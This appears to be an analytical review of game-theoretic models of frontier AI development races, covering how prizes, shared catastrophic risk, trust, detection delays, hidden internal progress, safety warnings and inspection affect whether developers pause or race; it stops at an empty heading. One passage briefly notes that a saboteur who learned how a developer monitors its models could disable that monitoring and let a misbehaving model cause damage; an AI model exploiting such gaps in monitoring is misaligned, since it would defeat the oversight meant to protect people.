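Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals' race already creates a 30 per cent chance of one. If the firm stays out, it loses 30 on average. If it joins, the chance rises to 32 per cent, but its expected share of the prize is worth 7, so its average loss falls to 25. It therefore joins, although it would be better off if nobody raced. It has this reason to race even if it suspects its rivals of nothing worse than wanting the same prize.

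*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect when developers deploy their systems. The expected damage appears in every developer's payoff, so it cancels out when a developer compares deploying now with waiting. This result is extreme, because a developer that could lower the overall danger by waiting would still have some reason to wait.

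Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety work and slower development, its rivals should slow down as well, and everyone may end up better off. In Kydd's theory, costly signals work by revealing that a player is trustworthy. In this model the firms already know each other's motives, and the commitment works by changing its rivals' incentives. By the same reasoning, companies have a selfish motive to support regulation, since a common rule relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

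Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical number, they can lower the risk of catastrophe because firms spend some of them on safety. Cutting every company's computing power could therefore raise that risk in an industry with few competitors.

### How much haste could the prize explain?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive contributes to the speed of AI development. In the paper's model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable during a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already, rises with capability and the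 speed of progress, and falls as the companies learn more about safety.

A catastrophe at any one of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its business and one also wins an extra prize. The earlier a company finishes, the better its chance of winning the prize. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one in three when all three are level.

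The racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would limit capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, nearly halting it. This would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. A rule that could add no more than a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent.

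To explain the difference, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a company would accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent, just enough to make up for receiving the rewards a month later. For a racing company, it is 8.3 per cent. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals, and this alone raises the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

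Gan first removes the contest but lets the companies keep ignoring two-thirds of the hazard they create. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 12, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. When Gan instead starts by making each company count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize, so removing either cause weakens the other.

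The prize also explains less if AI is less dangerous, as Gan's calculations for a full-speed risk of 25 per cent show.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Several of the most important inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize would make up half the industry's final value. Gan then set the importance of arriving early at whatever level would make the companies choose that research share. In the model, the prize therefore accounts for all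 the haste that impatience and the neglect of shared danger don't explain. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 per cent, those two causes would be more than enough to explain the haste without a contest.

Gan's model has no separate term for suspicion. Adding each company's fear of what a rival would do after winning would have the same effect in the equations as enlarging the prize, because both widen the gap between winning and losing. The calculation shows that a commercial prize could drive a race this fast, but it doesn't rule out fear as part of the cause.

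The number of competitors has a large effect. Two companies would use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 per cent risk. Four would use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent risk.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve by holding back. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. When one company holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it isn't.

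If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication would close the gap between companies, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model teams only learn from public information how far apart they are. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals could read them too.

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, and concluded that the accord would not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. The audits might still make companies put more effort into safety. If all three raised safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, and responded by raising capability research to 75 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Without the increase in capability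 research, it would fall further. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut the risk to 4 per cent.

The size of that response is doubtful. Real companies would lose revenue by moving computing power from serving customers to research, but the companies in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the race. The model also doesn't measure how well the audits work.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

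In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. Roussel and colleagues remove this limit in their model of a race between two states to build superintelligence. The harm from losing control can be many times the value of winning. If the race ends safely, the losing state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and corresponds to enmity in the earlier model.

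That gives self-interested states a reason to stop. For evenly matched states, the thresholds given earlier were 1.6 times the value of a safe win for a mutual pause to hold, and 8.9 times for each state to pause whatever the other does. Both figures apply when the more capable state is very likely to win. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

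The case for a pause also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of the assumed 15, again with little uncertainty, a mutual pause would require the harm from a catastrophe to be about 2.9 times the value of winning. The lower risk also reduces the advantage of racing in this calculation, because the model ties the speed a state gains to the safety it gives up.

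Roussel and colleagues call the world below the lower threshold "preemption" and describe states in it as driven by "the fear of the rival's first-mover advantage". Their equations would be the same if the states wanted that advantage for themselves, because *W* combines hostility with the ordinary benefits of winning. More hostility raises *W*, which raises the amount of harm needed to make a pause hold.

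They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These events show growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without believing that losing control would be worse than losing the race. The model also treats each state as one decision-maker and ends when either builds a superintelligence, so it leaves out elections and any attempt by the loser to catch up.

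### Haste without beliefs about rivals

Developers can end up rushing without forming any view of their rivals' intentions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the most successful strategy. Pairs of developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize, earning smaller amounts along the way. Some follow safety procedures, while others skip them to work faster but risk losing everything in a setback.

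When the prize is close and much larger than a developer's other earnings, the outcome depends mainly on speed and the chance of a setback. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

- If the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers do better on average when all of them skip precautions, and they do so.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if all were careful, but copying successful rivals leads them to skip precautions anyway.
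- Above 78 per cent, careful strategies win out.

The middle range exists because a reckless developer competing with a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, and others see the result and copy the winner. Han and colleagues also include developers that start out careful and then repeat whatever their opponent did last. Adding these developers, which react to conduct they have seen, does not shift the boundaries.

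When the prize is very distant, earnings along the way matter more and careful strategies do better. Han and colleagues sometimes recommend encouraging risk-taking in this setting. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which is little help in judging whether the public should accept the risk.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe development when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. In such an industry, a regulator might influence all developers through a small number of firms. The effect may be weaker at the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete directly.

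A developer may hurry because it is imitating others, because it faces a shared danger or because the prize is large, so its speed alone is poor evidence that it suspects its rivals. Cases in which trust changed while the prize stayed the same would be better evidence. These are hard to find in a real industry, but an experimenter can create them by fixing the payoffs and changing only what the players know about each other.

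## Models in which rivals cannot see or trust each other

Theorists, like experimenters, can vary how much rivals trust each other while keeping the prize fixed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does this with two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. The firms watch each other during the race and can respond to what they see, whereas each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once.

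Each firm's technology advances at a steady pace until the firm stops developing it, after which the firm cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

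### When each firm can see the other stop

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. Then neither firm races past a certain limit in any equilibrium. Each further month of development raises a firm's profits by some percentage, but it also risks all of its future profits. The limit is the point at which the monthly percentage gain no longer exceeds the monthly risk of losing those future profits.

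1. At the limit, a firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too.
2. So if one of two active firms stops there, the other sees this and follows immediately.
3. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, without giving its rival a lead, and it does so.

Firms that can see their rivals perfectly don't fear being left behind, but they still compete for customers. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the market is worth 30 per cent more a year to a firm that keeps developing, while the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent. (The paper leaves the unit of time open, and years are used here for convenience.) If the firms split the market evenly whatever they build, they stop after about one year. If the better product wins a larger share, development raises profits by up to 80 per cent a year for firms that are level, and the limit moves out to three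 and a half years. In one equilibrium, both firms continue until that limit.

Their formulas imply a 22 per cent chance of disaster before the limit in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. Neither firm suspects the other in either case, so the first-mover prize can make a finite race very dangerous even without suspicion.

### When news travels slowly

Transparency here means how quickly and reliably one developer can see what another has built or whether it has stopped. In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough on average, a firm never gains by stopping first. Both firms may then race for ever, each because the other does, which makes disaster certain in the end. Equilibria in which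 both firms stop still exist, so endless racing is possible but not inevitable.

With the rates in Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example read as yearly, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for an endless race with these numbers. The example has a discount rate of 0.1, so a firm values profits a year away about 10 per cent less, and a hazard of 1, so a year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. A firm's profits grow at 50 per cent a year while it develops and shrink at 25 per cent a year while its rival does.

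Even when each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped, both may hold out past the limit, because the second to stop keeps a small permanent lead. But that lead is worth less the sooner the second firm learns that the first has stopped, while every month of joint racing harms both. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

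### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival itself. Each firm is rational with some probability, and otherwise belongs to a "crazy" type that never stops. This type could equally be a zealot or a company whose investors won't let it stop. The reason doesn't matter to its rival, because waiting for it to stop is hopeless either way. Trust, in this model, is the probability that the rival is rational and would therefore stop once it learned that the other firm had stopped.

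In the same example, the detection rate is 0.5, so the average delay is two years. The example has five outcomes, each valued as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit.

- **Both race for ever.** Profits grow by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a year, while discounting and the hazard together take away 1.1. The value is 1/(1.1 − 0.25) = 1.18.
- **The firm stops and its rival never does.** Profits no longer grow, the rival erodes them, and the danger remains. The value is 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74.
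- **Both stop now.** Only discounting is left, so the value is 1/0.1 = 10.
- **The firm stops first and a rational rival follows when it hears.** The firm starts from 0.74 and has some chance of surviving to enjoy the 10. The value is 0.74 + (0.5/1.85) × (10 − 0.74) = 3.24.
- **A rational rival has stopped, and the firm races on until it finds out.** It earns growing profits during the wait, but may not live to see the end of it. The value is (1 + 0.5 × 10)/(0.5 + 1.1 − 0.5) = 5.45.

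Let *p* be the chance that the rival is rational. A firm that stops first has an expected payoff of 3.24*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*), compared with 1.18 from racing for ever. Stopping first is better if *p* is above 17 per cent.

The firms could instead agree to stop on the same date. A firm that keeps to the date expects 10*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*). If it breaks its word and waits for proof that its rival has stopped, it expects 5.45*p* + 1.18(1 − *p*). Keeping to the date is better if *p* is above 9 per cent.

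Below 9 per cent, no rational firm ever stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. From 9 to 17 per cent, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 17 per cent, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, so endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

These figures break the paper's condition that the discount rate must exceed 0.25 a year, the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. The condition keeps the value of a race finite even without a disaster. The values here stay finite anyway because the hazard also shrinks future profits, but the low discount rate makes restraint look easy. The first column of the table gives the values just worked out. The other two are the present author's calculations with the same formulas, one for a lower hazard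 and one for a discount rate that meets the condition.

| | Hazard 1, discount rate 0.1 | Hazard 0.55, discount rate 0.1 | Hazard 1, discount rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race for ever | 1.18 | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| Firm stops, rival never does | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Firm stops first, rival follows | 3.24 | 4.29 | 1.30 |
| Firm races on until it learns that its rival has stopped | 5.45 | 9.23 | 2.05 |
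| Both stop now | 10 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Trust needed to stop together | 9% | 64% | 19% |
| Trust needed to stop first | 17% | 44% | 47% |

In the middle column, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.55 cuts the chance of disaster in the first year of racing from 63 to 42 per cent, yet firms need far more trust before they will stop, because racing is now worth more than twice as much. A firm also now loses only 0.77 out of 10 by waiting for proof that a rival has stopped. Stopping together therefore takes more trust than stopping first, and the middle zone disappears. When trust is below 44 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 44 and 64 per cent, endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, but neither is stopping together at once, because each firm would rather wait to see whether the other stops.

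This is the clearest theoretical support for the suspicion argument. A fall in trust is enough to turn a pause into a race, even when the prize, the technology and the speed of detection stay the same. A firm that follows maximin never stops in any of the three columns, because the worst result of stopping (0.74 in the first) is always below the worst result of racing (1.18).

For firms that weigh probabilities, the size of the threshold matters a lot. In the original example, a firm refuses to stop first only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will never stop, which is an extreme degree of distrust. In the other two columns, a firm will race if it thinks the chances that its rival will stop are slightly worse than even, which is much easier to imagine among real competitors.

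Disaster remains possible even when trust passes a threshold. If each of the two firms has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is not, and that firm will race until disaster strikes. Two rational firms may also fail to stop. In the original example, Fudenberg and Koh's result implies that the chance of this is at most about 4 per cent when trust is at 50 per cent, and at most 24 per cent when trust is at 30 per cent.

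### Why faster detection can destroy restraint and then restore it

In this model, better information about a rival helps one kind of restraint and harms the other, so it is not a straightforward remedy for suspicion.

A firm that stops first is relying on its rival to find out and follow. The sooner the rival finds out, the less the firm falls behind and the less time both spend in danger, so faster detection makes stopping first more attractive. But firms that have agreed to stop on the same date are tempted to continue until they have proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection shortens that wait, so a firm loses less by breaking the agreement. If both firms wait for proof, neither will get it, because neither will have stopped.

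Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which trust is a little over 8 per cent. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can sustain an agreement to stop together. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, waiting becomes too tempting and they can only race. If it takes less than about seven months, restraint returns because stopping first is worth the risk.

With these numbers, the paper's formulas imply that faster detection can destroy restraint only in a narrow range, when trust lies between roughly 7 and 12 per cent. Above 12 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint agreement breaks down, and below 5 per cent even instant detection isn't enough. Still, a half-built inspection system that took a year to report a stop could undermine a joint pause that might have survived without it.

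Several of these results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If firms can start again, the argument for a finite limit under perfect sight no longer works, although the threat of a renewed race could also support an earlier stop. If the danger persists after firms stop, those facing a severe but constant hazard have "nothing left to lose", as Fudenberg and Koh put it, and the hazard cannot restrain them because stopping would not reduce it.

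### When companies can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than capability does at full speed. The leading system is dangerous only when its capability exceeds what safety work can handle. The hazard then grows or stays constant as the gap widens, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

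No firm in this model is crazy, and each can see the other's capability. Their choices depend on the size of the hazard. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, the hazard above the safe level is constant, the discount rate is 0.3, and development affects profits as in the previous example. If both firms pace themselves, profits grow by 0.125 a year, and pacing forever is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.125) = 5.71. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.05 + the hazard).

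If the hazard is below 12.5 per cent a year, racing is worth more to a firm than pacing, even when both firms race. A firm would therefore race even if it expected its rival to pace, so more trust would not change its decision.

When the hazard is between 12.5 and 25 per cent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. At 20 per cent, each firm gets 5.71 if both pace and 4 if both race, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival and gains only a brief period of safety.

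Above 25 per cent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because avoiding the danger is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

Suspicion can therefore change the outcome only in the middle range, whose width depends on how much each firm's progress reduces its rivals' profits. If a rival's progress reduced profits by 0.4 a year instead of 0.25, the range would run from 5 to 25 per cent. In this case, stronger competition makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because firms gain less from advancing together, but it also widens the range in which mistrust can prevent pacing.

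Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the boundaries would be 5 and 10 per cent, because firms that kept pace with it would give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience makes pacing more attractive when the hazard rises with distance from the safe level. They count only the firms' lost profits, so a company that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to pace itself.

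A race that begins out of mistrust may continue after the mistrust has gone if the firms have already gone too far. In the example with a hazard of 20 per cent, two firms that are level will pause if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because the growth they would give up and the danger they would face while waiting outweigh the safety they would gain at the end.

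### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for internal models by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, rivals don't know about it and it doesn't affect profits or danger.

Suppose both firms have been holding their pace to that of safety work, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing until the first of the faster models comes out. If safety work advances at half of full speed and the model takes a year to appear, the racing firm gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work, which the rival can't close by racing in response. A longer delay makes the lead larger and cheating more tempting. A firm that understands this has reason to worry even when its rival appears to be behaving well.

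Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which developers can sustain pacing. With the figures used above, it is less than 3 months if the hazard is 13 per cent a year, about 14 months at 15 per cent, and four and a half years at 20 per cent. At 25 per cent or more, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because even secret racing is too dangerous to be worth it. Hidden progress therefore does the most damage when the case for pacing is only just strong enough.

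The assumption that a capability is harmless until its maker deploys it matters. If an internal model could cause a disaster, a firm that raced in secret would expose itself to that danger sooner. This would weaken the temptation to race in secret, but nobody outside the firm would know to respond to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. They mention METR, which tests advanced AI systems, as a possible evaluator. The evaluators would only need to ensure that cheating was discovered before the cheater benefited, even if the companies still distrusted each other's motives.

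In the agreement game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments choose whether to pause their AI programmes or advance. Without monitoring they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by advancing even if it trusts the other to pause. Monitoring changes the payoffs, because a government that discovers a breach in time can respond before its rival is too far ahead to catch.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, an unanswered breach at 12 and a contested race at 3. It will keep to the agreement if the chance that a breach would be discovered in time is at least 2/9, or about 22 per cent. But it will accept monitoring only if the burden is no more than 7, the amount it gains by avoiding a race. A government that expects a race to go well gains less from an agreement, so it may not accept enough monitoring to make the agreement work.

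### When revealing capability calms a race or tightens it

Learning that a rival has slowed down is different from learning how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues study capability in a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. The set-up resembles Armstrong and colleagues', in which more information could make a race more dangerous, but here luck also affects who wins. If the two states' scores (capability minus safety level) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

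*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At zero, the outcome is pure luck. At 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins 95 per cent. At very high values, the state with the higher score is almost certain to win.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous than private information, which leads weak states to gamble, and public information is most dangerous when the race is close. Whether public information is safer than private depends on decisiveness (*m*). In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. As luck becomes more important, states in a close public race quickly restore their precautions, because cutting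 safety no longer improves their chances much. Under private information, most of the danger comes from weak states, which respond more slowly.

For AI, the value of openness therefore depends on whether a small lead would be decisive, which is one of the things people in the field disagree about most. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to become more decisive as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what the work required and were spending heavily on it. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities may calm a race in its early stages and intensify it near the end.

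Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical illustrations fit their theory only loosely. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in the 1950s, apparently hoping that the United States would give up, but the Americans built faster. After Sputnik publicly demonstrated a real Soviet capability in 1957, the Americans hurried again and launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile episode as a case of private information with a large gap, and Sputnik as a case of public information with a small one. But in both episodes, the Americans responded to signs of Soviet progress by speeding up.

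Their example of public information calming a race is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons don't try to catch up with those that have them. But those states receive civilian nuclear technology in return and risk penalties if they cheat, so the size of the gap may not be what restrains them.

The players in this model also interpret information correctly. Two states that don't know each other's capabilities still agree on how likely each possibility is. A worst-case planner would assume that its rival was level or slightly ahead, and so would behave as if every race were close. Revealing a large gap could calm such a planner more than the model implies, if the planner believed what it saw.

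Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser's carelessness cause disasters too, which seems closer to AI, where several companies train and test powerful systems at once. If the winner's and loser's safety levels affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows either side's capabilities, each state cuts its safety level by almost half. A state's precautions also make disaster less likely when its rival wins, and a hostile state gets little benefit from that.

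### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer that warns others about a danger may unintentionally reveal its progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects find such capabilities more often, so a rival may start its next training run sooner.

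Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the laboratory is advanced. If every laboratory with proof warned, the rival would speed up every time. Advanced laboratories have more to lose when the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and a warning becomes a weaker sign that a laboratory is advanced.

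Suppose an advanced laboratory loses 4 if its rival accelerates, and a less advanced one loses 1. Either laboratory gains 5 from reporting a dangerous finding but also loses anything from 0 to 20 by doing so. By Ding's formulas, advanced laboratories then report 15 per cent of their dangerous findings and the others about 23 per cent, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises the gain from reporting to 8, the laboratories report 24 and 36 per cent of their findings, but the rival speeds up after 80 per cent of the warnings. The mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories among those that report doesn't change, so an official who looked only at the reports would think the subsidy had worked and wouldn't notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

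How often this happens in practice is unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic publicly warned about its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model. Ding finds that public records aren't enough to establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall, even though some of them speed up the rival, if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory would not otherwise accept the downsides of giving one. The theory therefore doesn't imply that laboratories should keep dangers to themselves. Subsidies can undo this result, because a laboratory may then report for the money even when the faster race does more harm than the warning prevents. Adding a confidential channel that reaches fewer people can make the rival speed up less often after a public warning.

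## Secrecy: why a suspicious developer conceals, and what companies disclose

The laboratories in Ding's model keep quiet about some dangers because a warning would show a rival how advanced they are. Distrust gives a developer other reasons for secrecy. A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without paying to train it. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing anything, by training its own system on the answers the original gives to customers. Even a published result that leaves out the details can guide a rival, because knowing that an approach works saves it from spending money on approaches that don't.

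Fear of sabotage is another reason for secrecy, mainly for states. A developer that fears the kind of attack Katzke and Futerman describe will want to hide where its computers are and how it guards them. It also has reason to hide how it monitors its own models, since a saboteur who knew could disable the monitoring and let a misbehaving model cause damage. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal a project of the necessary size, but they also expect a race to happen in secret, without public input. Both could be true, because a project that foreign spies discover may still be hidden from the public.

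Only some of this secrecy depends on suspicion. A company that believed its rivals were entirely benign would still guard its training methods to protect its sales. Suspicion is a better explanation when a company hides something of little commercial value, or withholds information from one rival that it readily shares with another.

### Secret methods and secret progress

A developer can hide how it builds its systems, what they can do, or both. Hiding methods helps preserve a lead by making it harder for rivals to catch up. When developers hide their progress, everyone has to guess how large the lead is. A leader that plans for the worst will treat every race as close, so it may never feel safe enough to use its lead for testing.

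The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for keeping methods secret in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone had the same algorithms and code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front at the end of the race. Suppose a reliable way of controlling a very powerful AI took six months to design and test after the rest of the system was finished. In a close race, a developer that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The same could happen if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

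It is unclear how much of a lead secrecy gives a developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example, and part of it must come from money and computing power rather than secrecy. But the comparison covers only released models, so it understates the lead of a company that has a better model it hasn't released.

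Bostrom reached different conclusions about different kinds of information.

| What a developer reveals | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Useful early, dangerous near the end | Rivals end up closer together, which makes it harder to pause |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Governments and the public can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Safety methods and known risks | Good, if they give away little else | Outsiders can use and improve them |
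| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Openness can build trust and reduce the pressure to cut safety |

A developer could therefore start out open and become secretive later. But as Bostrom pointed out, openness that can be reversed doesn't guarantee that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons to want openness.

Secrecy can also keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. Few people would want a company to publish the code for an autonomous weapon or details of an unpatched flaw in widely used software.

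Secrecy harms safety partly by excluding outside critics. Bostrom suggested that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because a system that can't do its job soon fails in obvious ways. Outsiders may correct this optimism, and they may also care more about the public good than people whose income depends on the product. However, a team of unusually conscientious researchers might lose focus if it let in less careful outsiders.

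Developers that don't share safety findings also have to discover the same flaws separately. Tight security can even slow safety research inside a company, because people who study how models misbehave need wide access to the newest ones. Secrecy has these effects whatever the reason for it, so a developer that hides its work only to protect its profits loses the same outside help as one that fears an enemy.

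### Inspection can reassure a rival and arm it

If secrecy makes rivals suspicious, a developer with nothing to hide could let them inspect its work. States can let rivals inspect their arms, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would reveal cheating without putting the inspected side at too much risk.

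Suppose one state wants to inspect another that might arm, and a lasting peace is worth 10 to them in total. If they fought or raced now, the first state would get 5 and the second 4. Secret arming would raise the second state's prospects to 8 if it succeeded, but each year's attempt reduces its payoff by 0.1 and has a one in five chance of success. Both states value next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's. By Coe and Vaynman's formulas, the second state will keep to an agreement if inspectors have at least a 61 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt, provided inspection reveals nothing else of value.

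The inspectors may also learn things that would be useful in a conflict. In this example, if that raises the first state's prospects from 5 to more than about 5.3, a military gain of only 6 per cent, no agreement can last, because the two states' alternatives are then worth more in total than the agreement.

In this theory, distrust leads to secrecy when honest disclosure would also reveal a weakness. If inspection revealed nothing the other side could exploit, even bitter enemies could agree to it, because they would rely on the inspectors instead of trusting each other.

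Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared being overthrown. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to remove, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials wrongly took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme for years and planned to resume its work once sanctions ended.

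Britain had a different weakness to hide between the world wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. An AI company might likewise keep quiet because it is behind or has poor security, and a rival that assumed the worst would mistake its silence for a hidden breakthrough.

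The great powers of the time limited their battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies and newspapers could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. A large AI data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship, but it is more importantly like the aircraft factory, because outsiders can't easily tell whether its computers are serving customers or training a more powerful model. Inspectors might find out, but they might also learn the methods that rivals most want to copy.

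The solution may be to measure progress without exposing methods. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept these themselves. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others. The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest could do the same for AI if they reported how capable a company's models were but not how the company had built them. Both sides would have to trust that the evaluators were impartial and that the other had not infiltrated them, and the Iraqi case shows why they might not.

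### What companies publish

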